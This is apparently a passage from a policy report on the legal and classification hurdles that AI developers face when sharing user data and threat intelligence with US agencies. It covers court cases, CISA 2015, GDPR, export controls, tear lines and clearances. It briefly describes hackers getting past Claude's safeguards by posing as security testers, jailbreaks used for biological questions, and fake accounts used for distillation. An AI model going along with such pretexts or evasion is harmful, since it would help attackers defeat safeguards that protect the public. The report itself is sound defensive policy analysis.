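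Later appeals court rulings conflict. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that police needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed. The Sixth Circuit had decided the opposite on similar facts a year earlier. A conversation that only a classifier has flagged may therefore be riskier for an AI developer to pass on than one that a person has reviewed.

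The ruling most helpful to companies is *United States v. Rosenow* (2022). Yahoo had investigated users who were buying child abuse material from the Philippines, and had been in contact with the FBI while doing so. The Ninth Circuit held that Yahoo was still acting for itself, because it had business reasons to remove these users and the law required it to report the material it found but not to search for it.

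### Why a specific request is risky

An agency that wants a developer's help has to guess where its request would fall between the railways and Yahoo. In the water-plant example, the agency might warn developers that foreign buyers are interested in pump controllers. A developer that then searched its records to protect its own service would look much like Yahoo. But if the agency supplied the man's email address and asked what he had been typing, the developer would have little reason of its own to search, and a judge could easily conclude that it was acting on the government's behalf.

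Unfortunately, the specific message is also the useful one. An agency can reduce the risk by sending the address without asking for anything back and letting the developer decide whether to look and whether to report, but the agency is then less likely to learn the answer.

If a court found a search unlawful, it could exclude the evidence and much of what investigators found by using it. An intelligence agency that never plans to prosecute may worry less about exclusion, but the Fourth Amendment applies whether or not there is a trial. The FBI may also want to bring charges after another agency has requested the data.

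### When the target is a foreigner abroad

The constitutional risk mostly disappears if the user is a foreigner outside the United States. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from American agents. Lower courts have since applied that reasoning to foreigners' messages that the government collected inside the United States. An agency could therefore ask a developer about a known Chinese officer in Beijing with little risk of violating the Fourth Amendment.

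The developer first has to know that the user is that officer. A VPN can hide where he is, and he may be using an API key stolen from an American. If the agency instead asks for every user who has typed a certain kind of prompt, the developer has to search Americans' conversations to answer.

The Stored Communications Act protects foreigners too. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which contains the Stored Communications Act, protected an Indian citizen's emails on American servers. A developer therefore can't volunteer a foreign spy's prompts to the government just because he is foreign.

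Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has also let the government compel American companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. Pervaiz (2026) points out in *The Stored Communications Act at 40* that the definitions of the two services covered by that act also help determine which companies Section 702 covers. A ruling that chatbots fall outside those definitions would let developers volunteer more user data, but it might also give them grounds to resist demands under Section 702.

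### Americans' data inside the agencies

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, lets intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about "US persons" only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. US persons include citizens, permanent residents and most American companies, so the rule covers OpenAI and many of its customers. Analysts normally replace the names of US persons with a phrase like "a US company", and a reader who needs the real name has to request it.

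A developer doesn't usually record its customers' citizenship, so an agency that received its reports would have to work out which reports concerned US persons and whether it had a valid reason to keep each one. When an agency masks the names of US persons in its own reports, an analyst may read that a foreign service is targeting "a US company" without learning which developer to warn.

Civil-liberties groups doubt that these safeguards are keeping up with the agencies' use of AI. Officers who search certain surveillance databases for information about an American must log and justify the search. Restore the Fourth's *Why bother querying FISA databases when you can prompt instead* warns that they could avoid these requirements by asking an AI model instead. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that a June 2026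 memorandum replaced detailed protections for rights with a general reference to the privacy of "American citizens". The phrase excludes permanent residents, whom the older rules protect.

### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any developer that offers its service to people in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It requires the developer to have a legal ground for each use of those people's personal data, including sending it to a government.

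Developers will find it hard to establish a legal ground under EU data protection law for voluntarily reporting user data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company can't normally claim a "legitimate interest" in sharing data to help the police, because this is unrelated to its business. A legal duty to report would be a valid ground only if it came from EU or member-state law, so a new American statute wouldn't be enough. Developers have a better argument when they are protecting their own systems or when somebody's life is at risk. For the worst violations, regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

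Demands from American authorities also create a conflict, because under the GDPR a foreign court order doesn't by itself justify sending data abroad unless a treaty or similar agreement supports it. In findings printed in GovInfo's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, Congress acknowledged that the Stored Communications Act may require disclosures "that foreign law prohibits", and pointed to international agreements as the remedy.

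Volunteering user data also carries a wider commercial risk. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement under which thousands of companies moved Europeans' data to the United States, because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. A lower EU court upheld the replacement in 2025. If developers regularly volunteered Europeans' conversations to the NSA, the next challenger would have new evidence against it.

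### The civil-liberties objection

Civil-liberties groups would object to wider sharing even if every disclosure were lawful. The ACLU calls companies' databases "surveillance gold mines" because they hold records on everybody before anyone is suspected of anything. Pfefferkorn observes that many people now use a chatbot in place of a search engine and that some get very emotionally attached to it. Chatbots make companies' records more intimate, since users may type things about their health, marriage or politics that they have never told another person. Many would stop doing so if they thought a government analyst might read what they wrote.

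An investigator must convince a judge to get a warrant, but no judge reviews voluntary sharing, and the user may never find out about it. The ACLU argues that many people have to rely on the company to challenge an unlawful demand because they don't know about it or can't challenge it themselves. A company that has agreed to report suspicious customers is poorly placed to defend them in this way.

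Governments can also change whom they treat as suspicious. The ACLU's brief cites 2026 reports of federal attempts to identify people who had criticised the immigration authorities. Stanford CIS (2025) asks whether OpenAI would fight a warrant based on prompts about protests or abortion, and whether its chief executive's ties to the administration would affect its response.

Government use of such powers also tends to grow. After Google began complying with "geofence" warrants, which require data on every phone near a crime scene, they came to make up more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States, according to Pfefferkorn. Google eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply.

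The earlier invented example is a strong argument against sending conversations to agencies in bulk, because even after two rounds of review, most of the people the developer reported had done nothing wrong.

### Whether patterns are enough

Supporters of wider sharing can reply that agencies seldom need users' conversations. A developer could report only patterns of behaviour, and only those of foreign actors. Hersman's proposal partly does this by leaving out identifiable user logs. Proposals for a joint centre also include internal firewalls, which a later section examines.

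Developers can share much useful information about threats without giving the government user data. Anthropic, for example, could explain how hackers got past its safeguards in 2025 without naming any user or handing over a transcript. Other developers could then adjust their own safeguards, and agencies could learn how a foreign intelligence service works.

A report that omits names could still expose its subject if it quotes an unusual prompt. In 2025, federal investigators knew a child-exploitation suspect only by an online username. He had told an undercover agent that he asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The government got a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify whoever had entered that prompt, according to the Congressional Research Service.

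Limiting reports to foreigners is difficult because investigators are often still trying to establish a user's nationality. Anthropic and OpenAI infer it from language, working hours and network addresses. A rule requiring strong evidence that a user is foreign would keep them from reporting doubtful cases, where an agency's files would help most, but a looser rule would allow reports on Americans who write in Chinese or use a foreign VPN.

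And patterns can't solve the water-plant case at all, because only the email address connects the man's two accounts to the agency's list.

It would be better for developers to share patterns freely and disclose identities only in response to legal process. If a pattern worried the FBI, the bureau could obtain the email address and payment details with a subpoena or a national security letter, a written demand it can issue itself for basic records in spying and terrorism cases. To obtain the conversations, it would need a warrant or an order from the foreign intelligence court. This would protect most users, but it only works once somebody has grounds for suspicion, and in the water-plant case nobody does until the three fragments are together. The FBI could perhaps ask both developers which of the 400 addresses have accounts, without seeing any prompts. But it would then be collecting information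 on hundreds of ordinary suppliers, and the agency would have to show both companies its list.

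## Legal protection and legal risk for companies that share

The privacy rules in the last section have a large exception for information about cyberattacks. The 2015 Act lets a company share a "cyber threat indicator" with another company or the federal government "notwithstanding any other provision of law". This overrides the Stored Communications Act, so a developer can share an indicator without meeting one of that law's exceptions. But Congress wrote the Act for attacks on computers, and many threats that AI developers find are of other kinds.

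### What counts as a cyber threat indicator

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of the following:

- probing or watching a computer system for weak points, if this is linked to a known or suspected threat
- a security flaw, or a way of exploiting one
- a way of defeating a security control
- a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
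- unauthorised remote control of a system
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of any stolen data
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, as long as no other law prohibits disclosing it.

A "cybersecurity threat" is an action on or through a computer system that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the data on it. The definition excludes actions that the First Amendment protects and actions that only break the terms of a consumer service.

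The word "necessary" limits how much a developer can send. If one prompt in a hacker's year of conversations contains an attack program, the developer can share that prompt, but it would struggle to justify sending the whole year's conversations.

The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* also requires a company, before it shares, to remove anything it knows to be personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. It can do this by hand or with software. In the case of the French-speaking hacker who used stolen API keys, Anthropic would probably have had to remove the names of the keys' owners. The requirement seems to work reasonably well. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) reports that recent reviews by government inspectors found no personal information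 shared in breach of the Act.

It is less clear whether a developer is allowed to send the email address that a hacker used to open an account. The address relates directly to the threat, so the company needn't remove it. But it doesn't describe a flaw or a method of attack, so it may qualify only under the last item on the list, which excludes anything that another law, such as the Stored Communications Act, prohibits disclosing. A cautious lawyer could conclude that the 2015 Act lets the developer describe the attack to an agency but not say who carried it out.

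### What the Act protects a company from

| Risk to the company | Protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must promptly dismiss claims over sharing or receiving an indicator | Reports to the federal government must go through an approved channel |
| Antitrust claims | Rivals may exchange indicators and help one another against cyber threats | No price-fixing, boycotts, or exchange of prices, customer lists or competitive plans |
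| Public-records requests | Federal and state bodies must withhold indicators from the public | The law may still require disclosure in a criminal case |
| Regulation | Governments may not use an indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities | An indicator may inform new rules on cybersecurity |

The condition on protection from lawsuits makes it harder for a company to deal directly with an intelligence agency. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), a company that reports to the federal government is protected only if it follows the Act's rules on channels. Under those rules, emails, web forms and automated feeds normally go through the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. The president may approve a second channel, but the U.S. Code forbids placing it in the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

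A developer that emails an indicator straight to the NSA may therefore be acting lawfully but without protection from a lawsuit. The NSA should still receive reports sent to Homeland Security the approved way, because Homeland Security has to pass them on to six other parts of the government, including the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. After its first report, the developer may discuss that indicator directly with another agency.

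Besides defending networks, agencies can use the information they receive to look for the source of an attack, respond to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and prosecute certain crimes, including espionage and theft of trade secrets. The limit on regulatory use covers only a company's "lawful activities" and the steps it takes to meet mandatory standards. A developer whose report revealed that it had ignored a legal duty couldn't count on that protection.

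The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* adds that the Act doesn't override contracts, so a developer that has promised a business customer confidentiality would still have to check whether that promise allows sharing. The Act also doesn't let agencies demand information from a company, or withhold their own indicators until the company supplies some. That should help a developer argue that it searched its records for its own reasons, as Yahoo did, and not as the government's agent. The U.S. Code excludes foreign governments from the bodies that may receive an indicator under the Act, so an American developer that warns British intelligence about a hacker has to rely on other law.

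### Four reports tested against the definition

The Act is best suited to sharing information about hacking campaigns. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic could have shared the attack methods, the flaws the hackers exploited and a description of the stolen data under it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites that case as a reason AI companies and the government need to share information.

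The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers, and that method probably qualifies too. The Act defines a security control as something that protects "an information system", which need not belong to the company running the control. A safeguard that keeps a model from attacking other people's networks fits that wording.

A biological weapons query does not qualify as a cyber threat indicator under the Act. A user who asks a model how to make a biological virus spread more easily isn't attacking a computer, so there is no cybersecurity threat for an indicator to describe. If the user got past the model's safeguards with a jailbreak, the developer could try calling the jailbreak a method of defeating a security control, but a safeguard against biological questions doesn't obviously protect any computer system. The Act does allow the government to use an indicator to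 prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction, but a company must first have found something about a cyberattack to report.

Most influence operations also fall outside the definition. The propagandists whom OpenAI banned were writing comments about data centres and tariffs. The First Amendment may not protect foreigners abroad, but posting a misleading comment doesn't damage a computer or the data on it. Using a false name on a social network generally breaks the network's terms, but the Act excludes actions that only break a service's terms. If the same propagandists had stolen real people's passwords to post from their accounts, a developer could have reported the theft under the Act, but not the propaganda.

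Distillation is the hardest case to decide. A developer could argue that a Chinese firm was trying to extract confidential information, namely the abilities it had spent years and a great deal of money building into its model. If the firm used fake accounts and disguised its requests to avoid detection, it also defeated security controls. But the firm received only answers that the model was designed to give to customers, so a court might see a breach of contract rather than an attack on a computer. The exclusion for breaches of terms mentions only "consumer" services, so it may not apply to a firm that signed up as a business. Even then, the developer would have to show an attempt to harm a system or its data.

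Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information. He told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but that he would "absolutely" like Congress to add definitions for things like distillation attacks (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

A developer may share a report that the Act does not cover if no other law prevents it, but the Stored Communications Act applies again and the company loses the protections in the table. Of these four reports, the one about biological weapons concerns the threat that could kill the most people, but the Act gives it almost no protection.

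The Act wouldn't solve the water-plant case either, because until somebody puts the fragments together, neither developer can be confident that it is looking at a cyber threat and that the Act applies. The Act's definition of an information system does expressly include programmable logic controllers, which often run pumps. The Congressional Research Service says the definitions don't explicitly capture equipment of this kind, but the text lists it.

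### Two lapses and a run of short extensions

Congress originally set the Act to expire after about ten years. Since September 2025, it has extended the Act only for short periods, mostly through bills that fund the government.

| Period | Status of the Act | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force | Original term |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed | Congress missed the deadline as the government shut down |
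| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force | The bill that reopened the government revived the Act |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed | The first extension ran out |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force | A second extension |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force | A September funding bill prevented a third lapse |

Published counts of the lapses differ. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) mentions only the one during the 2025 shutdown. Matishak (2026) writes in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the law has lapsed "a handful of times". *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) lists two, with dates from CISA's guidance. The first lasted six weeks and the second three days. No other lapse is dated, so two is the best count. Matishak may be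 including deadlines that Congress only just met.

On 8 December 2026, three days before the Act was due to expire again, House leaders released another funding bill. Matishak reports that it would keep the government open until 19 March 2027 and extend the Act. The House had not yet passed the bill, so a third lapse was still possible. Senators were also negotiating a larger package that might renew Section 702, the foreign surveillance power described earlier. Section 702 expired earlier in 2026, but surveillance under it can continue until a court certification ends in March.

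A lapse doesn't make sharing illegal. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the Act still protects anything a company shared before the expiry date, but not what it shares afterwards. During a lapse, a developer would have to go back to looking for an exception in the Stored Communications Act each time it wanted to share something.

### The fight over renewal

Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long-term renewal. He wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He told Roll Call that it would outlaw "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters". His complaint goes back to the Biden administration, when CISA tried to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

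Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the 2015 Act with the agency that has the same initials. The Act's text partly supports Peters, since its definition of a threat already excludes protected speech. Paul's concern about informal pressure on companies is legitimate, but the Act doesn't cause that pressure, and letting the Act expire wouldn't end it. His objection would be stronger if Congress extended the Act to influence operations, because officials and companies would then be exchanging legally protected reports about what people had written.

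In November 2026, a coalition of 35 industry groups, which included banks and utilities, pressed Congress to extend the protections through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*. The coalition wanted negotiators on the annual defence bill to keep a House provision that would do this. Its letter argued that the speed at which defenders share depends on legal certainty. A company has less reason to hire staff, write procedures and connect its systems to the government's if the protection may expire in ten weeks.

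The Trump administration wants a ten-year renewal without changes. Daniel prefers a medium-length one, which would give Congress time to update the definitions for AI. Daniel's plan looks better for AI developers. A ten-year renewal would give them certainty about hacking reports, but it could also remove the pressure to deal with biology and distillation. Either plan would be better than another three-month extension.

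An extension should become politically easier in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Maggie Hassan, who is likely to replace Paul as chair, co-sponsored Peters' bill for a ten-year extension.

### Whether sharing fell during a lapse

Information sharing did not collapse when the law first lapsed. Baker McKenzie's *CISA Liability Protections Terminate* quotes a former Defense Department adviser who had predicted that sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight". Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reports that Homeland Security said it would keep its automated system running even if the law lapsed.

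Axios' *Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved* (2025) reports that, two weeks into the lapse, industry sources said companies were sharing more slowly because they were consulting their lawyers more often. The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025) quotes a senior CISA official as saying about two weeks later that sharing was "holding steady". He credited existing relationships but worried about what would happen later. Both accounts can be true, because a company might send as many reports as before but take longer over each one.

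None of these people gave figures for how many indicators were shared before and during the lapse. The industry sources had reason to stress the damage, and the official had reason to show that his agency was coping. Even a measured fall would be hard to attribute to the lapse, since Daniel says CISA has been sending out fewer alerts because of cuts in staff and funding.

Daniel hasn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations that were not already taking part. That effect probably matters more for AI developers. A bank that has exchanged indicators for a decade can continue through a six-week gap, but a developer setting up its first arrangement with the government may wait.

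The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that work under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) reported that several experts saw insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for people defending networks with AI. It lists better sharing of threat information as one of 16 policy options.

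The GAO's experts also thought that uncertainty about liability was a major reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times. They added that the Act's age makes AI-specific threats hard to report. The GAO drew on published research, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts, so its report is good evidence of what specialists believe, but it doesn't measure how many reports companies withheld.

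### Antitrust risk when rivals pool information

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. If they talk regularly about threats, they could also discuss prices, release dates or which customers to serve. Hersman notes that antitrust concerns arise when leading developers appear to be pooling information for their mutual benefit.

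The 2015 Act removes most of this risk for cyber threat indicators, but not for the other kinds of report. The Act's antitrust exemption probably didn't cover OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the influence network in Kenya, but nobody is likely to sue over the tip, since it had no obvious effect on prices or competition.

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that details of an attack are usually technical and very different from a company's prices or business plans. The Justice Department had reached a similar view in 2000, when it reviewed a plan for electricity companies to exchange information about cyber threats.

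The 2014 statement covers cybersecurity, so developers can apply its reasoning to biological threats only by analogy. It describes how two agencies intend to enforce the law, and it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private companies, which can sue for three times their losses. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the statement had cited. They left the statement in place, but companies lost some of the guidance on how to apply it.

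The legal risk depends mostly on what developers do after sharing information. If Anthropic tells OpenAI how a group of hackers disguises its requests, each company can decide separately whether to change its safeguards. But if several developers agree to refuse service to the same firm, they come closer to a boycott, which the 2015 Act expressly doesn't permit. Distillation is especially awkward because the suspected thief is also a competitor. American developers that jointly shut out a Chinese AI firm would have a strong security argument, but the firm could reply that they were protecting their market. It is safer for each developer to decide independently what to do about the account and to record its reasons.

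### When export controls make silence safer

A developer can commit an export offence without sending anything abroad. American export controls cover both goods and technical information, including some information about making dangerous pathogens, chemical weapons and missiles. Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technical information with a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents but does apply to many engineers on work visas.

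A tester in San Francisco might get a model to explain how to overcome a difficult step in producing a controlled toxin, then send the prompts and the answer to a colleague, a foreign citizen on a work visa who maintains the company's biological classifier. If the answer contains controlled technology, she might need a government licence before sending it to him, depending on the toxin, the level of detail and his nationality. Information that is already public is generally exempt, but the most worrying answers go beyond what anyone has published.

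She would have a similar problem if she sent the file to the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government. Wilful violations can carry up to 20 years in prison, and companies can face large civil fines even for mistakes. Hersman argues that this makes "non-disclosure, rather than information sharing, the safer course".

Writing the finding down is also risky, because a model that gave the answer to a tester may also have given it to customers abroad, and the tester's report could become evidence of that. The 2015 Act's limit on regulatory use wouldn't protect the company, because the finding isn't a cyber threat indicator. The export rules have exemptions for disclosing software vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents, but these don't cover a finding about a toxin.

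Hersman doesn't cite a case in which the government punished an AI developer for sharing a safety finding, and prosecutors would have little reason to pursue a company that was trying to fix a dangerous model. Export controls generally don't stop an American developer from telling an American agency what it found. They cause more trouble when the developer needs its own foreign staff to understand the problem, or wants to warn a rival or an allied government. A company can reduce the risk by letting only US citizens and permanent residents handle such findings, but this may exclude the person best able to repair the classifier. New safe harbours could ease the problem for biology and chemistry, but separate secrecy rules also cover findings about nuclear weapons.

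## How secret intelligence reaches people who can use it

Most of what intelligence agencies know about threats is classified, so a warning for a developer usually starts as a report that nobody at the company is allowed to read. An official has to decide which parts can leave the agency, and the company needs somebody who is authorized to receive them.

### Who controls a classified report

Most of the rules on classification come from the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), an executive order that President Obama signed. It sets three levels according to the harm that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to national security for Confidential information, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority can classify information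 for the first time. Analysts who later quote or summarise it have to carry over its markings. The government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that somebody produced for it, which usually excludes what a developer finds by testing its own model.

The agency that writes a report keeps a lot of control over where it goes. Another agency that receives the report may normally pass it to cleared people elsewhere, but the first agency can forbid this with a marking called ORCON, short for "originator controlled". If the CIA marked a report ORCON, CISA, which deals with companies all the time, would need the CIA's permission before showing it to anyone at a developer. Intelligence from an ally may also carry that government's restrictions.

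The order also lets officials classify a combination of individually unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new and damaging. In the water-plant example, an agency that matched the two developers' records with its own list of addresses might have to keep the result secret. The developers might never learn what the match revealed, even though they supplied two of the three fragments.

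### Why agencies protect sources and methods

Classification mainly protects sources and methods, the people and techniques an agency uses to obtain secrets. A report can give away a source without naming anyone. If only four people knew that an experiment had failed, a government that sees a report of the failure has four suspects. If the agency learned about the failure from intercepted email, the laboratory can change how it communicates, and the agency may lose access that took years to gain. *Unauthorized Disclosures of Classified Information*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, warns that leaks may compromise sources and methods.

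Acting on intelligence can expose it too. During the Second World War, the Allies sometimes sent a reconnaissance plane over a convoy they had already located by breaking enemy codes, so that the enemy would think the plane had found it. A developer that suddenly blocks the exact question a foreign laboratory was about to ask may likewise alert the laboratory to a leak. The developer could hide its interest by blocking a wider range of questions, but it would then refuse more questions from honest researchers.

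### How an official writes a tear line

A tear line marks the place in a classified report where a version rewritten for more readers begins. In a printed report, a reader could tear off the part below the line and pass it on. ODNI's directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (2012) requires the rewritten text to stay consistent with the original while leaving out sources, methods and operational details. Authors may also leave out some information supplied by allies and any sensitive compartmented information, a tightly restricted category. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) tells authors to write at the lowest classification level that still protects the secrets.

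Agencies must attach a tear line to most threat reports that carry the ORCON marking. Exemptions include finished analysis that draws on many kinds of source. If a report has no suitable tear line, another agency can request one. The request must state who will read the text and why, and it may suggest wording, subject to the originating agency's approval. A routine request should get a response within seven days. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or to the United States, including its critical infrastructure. An agency that refuses must give reasons, and the requester can appeal to the head of that agency. If the agencies still disagree, their heads can take the dispute to the Director of National Intelligence.

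These requests pass between agencies. A developer can't ask for a version of a report it has never heard of, so it depends on an official who has read the report, realises that an AI company could use it and asks on the company's behalf.

ODNI has a stricter rule for unevaluated reports that identify particular Americans, places in the United States or methods of attack. Agencies must issue these reports with an unclassified tear line that describes the source as "potentially credible" or of "undetermined" credibility. The list of 400 addresses in the water-plant example probably wouldn't trigger this rule, because it doesn't mention a water plant.

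### What survives at each level

Suppose an employee of a foreign institute tells the CIA that the institute's scientists are stuck on one step in purifying a toxin and plan to ask an American chatbot for help while posing as vaccine researchers. This table shows which details might remain as officials rewrite the CIA's report for wider audiences.

| Detail | Top Secret original | Secret version | Unclassified tear line |
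|---|---|---|---|
| Source | An employee who meets a CIA officer abroad | "A source with direct access" | "Potentially credible" |
| Laboratory | Name, address and director | Name | "A foreign laboratory" |
| Technical problem | The toxin, the step and three failed attempts | The toxin and the step | "Toxin production" |
| Use of AI | The cover story and the week they plan to start | The cover story | "May seek help from AI models" |
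| What a developer could do | Look for the accounts that week and block the question | Look for the accounts and block the question | Very little |

The failed attempts are the first technical detail to be removed, because few people know about them. The laboratory's name stays in for one more level, but publishing it would show that the CIA has some kind of access there. The hardest decision is whether to include the step itself, because the developer needs it more than any other detail, but perhaps only the laboratory's own staff know they are stuck on it.

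In a more useful unclassified version, the writer might ask developers to look closely at questions about purifying any of ten related toxins, especially from users who describe vaccine work. The writer has to understand both toxins and classifiers, because a poorly chosen list could reveal the real toxin or cover so much ordinary research that the developer couldn't act on the warning.

### The executive and the engineer

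Suppose a senior executive at a developer holds a Secret clearance, reads the Secret version in a secure room, and learns of a gap in the company's biological classifier. The engineer who maintains the classifier has no clearance, so the executive can't tell him which toxin or step to look for, because that is the classified part. She can't tell him to block those questions either, since the instruction would contain the same information. If she typed it into the classifier's training data herself, she would be putting a secret on an ordinary company computer where many colleagues could read it.

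The executive's best option is probably to ask the agency for a new tear line written for the engineer. The agency could also give the engineer a one-time briefing, sometimes called a read-on, in which a person without regular access sees particular information once and promises to keep it secret. Hersman expects a joint centre to rely on a small core of cleared experts and to use read-ons for the most sensitive subjects. After a read-on, the engineer could fix the classifier, but he couldn't explain the change to the colleagues who review his code. They might also work out the secret from the change itself.

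In an emergency, an agency head can disclose classified information to people who aren't normally eligible. The White House order limits this to responding to imminent threats to life and defending the homeland, and the information stays classified afterwards. A laboratory that may need another two years to make a weapon would probably not qualify.

The last possibility is to wait for the agency to downgrade the report to a lower classification level or declassify it. An official who classifies information is supposed to set a date or event for ending the classification. The default is ten years if the official can't choose an earlier date or event, and the period can be as long as 25 years. Hersman argues that downgrading reports after a set time will be essential for sharing intelligence about AI threats. This would work well for details of a cover story that the laboratory will drop within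 months, but less well for information that identifies the source, who may still work there in 20 years.

### Clearing a person

A person can apply for a security clearance only if an agency, or a company that already does classified work, sponsors them and shows that the job requires access. With rare exceptions, the applicant must be a US citizen. Investigators check the person's record, finances and foreign contacts, and officials then decide whether to grant the clearance. Clearance holders may read a piece of information at their level only if their work requires it, a rule called "need to know".

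ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with security clearances, reports the latest clearance processing times for people in industry. The figures come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the government's largest provider of background investigations.

| Stage | Secret, days | Top Secret, days |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
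| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

If a sponsor started an engineer's Secret application when the CIA report arrived, the engineer would typically wait more than six months and be cleared long after the laboratory had asked its question. The wait has been growing. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret in the last quarter of 2025. Those figures cover only the fastest 90% of cases, so one applicant in ten waited longer.

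Official announcements can make the process look faster than it is. The *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees reform of government vetting, highlights the fastest investigations in over a decade. By the end of March 2026, they took an average of 44 days for Secret cases and 57 for Top Secret. But these figures leave out the time taken to decide each case, which is more than half of an industry applicant's wait. The council's *QPR Legacy Metrics* (2026) says the full process was still slow across the government, though it had started to improve.

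Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable. GAO found that much of the data reported to Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 underestimated how long clearances took. It also found that initial Top Secret cases took steadily longer from 2022 to 2025.

Government agencies also have to wait for their own staff to be cleared. CISA is trying to rebuild after cutting its workforce, and its chief says roughly 250 prospective hires are awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026). Until those people arrive, CISA has fewer staff who can read a secret report and work out which company to warn.

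### Clearing a company

A company needs a facility clearance before it can hold classified information. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, usually because the company needs the information for a contract. Its most senior managers need their own clearances. To keep the most sensitive material, the company has to build a room that shuts out phones and listening devices, and install computers that never connect to its normal network.

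Officials also check whether foreign owners, lenders or directors could influence the company. They may accept a foreign investor if the company keeps that investor away from classified work. A developer that has raised billions from foreign funds would have more to explain than one with only American shareholders. Many large cloud companies have an advantage because they already do classified work. For example, the National Nuclear Security Administration announced a cloud service for secret nuclear weapons data that it had set up with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026).

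*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) lists wider access to government vetting among the ways agencies could voluntarily help developers. Vetting would help a company find spies on its staff, but it wouldn't by itself entitle anyone to read intelligence.

### Why foreign staff make this harder

The citizenship rule for clearances is stricter than the export rules described earlier. A permanent resident may receive controlled technical information at work but normally can't get a clearance, even after decades in the United States. AI developers recruit worldwide, so the engineer in the example may well be a foreign citizen.

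Reliable figures on the citizenship of developers' staff are hard to find, but the rule could have a large effect even if most engineers are US citizens. Suppose that 30% of a developer's engineers are foreign citizens and that changing a safeguard takes four people. If the developer chose those four without regard to citizenship, the chance that all of them were US citizens would be about 24% (0.7⁴).

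A company could build a safeguards team only from cleared citizens, but it might lose some of the people best suited to the work. The team would also have to keep the reasons for its decisions from everyone who tests, reviews or repairs the system. Hersman concludes that spreading sensitive intelligence widely inside companies with foreign staff is neither realistic nor appropriate. If Hersman is right, most of the people who maintain safeguards will see only a tear line, the sanitized version of a report.

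### Nuclear information is secret from the start

Information is normally open until an official classifies it. The main exception is certain information about nuclear weapons, called Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes secret from the moment anyone produces it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this applies even to a student who works it out alone.

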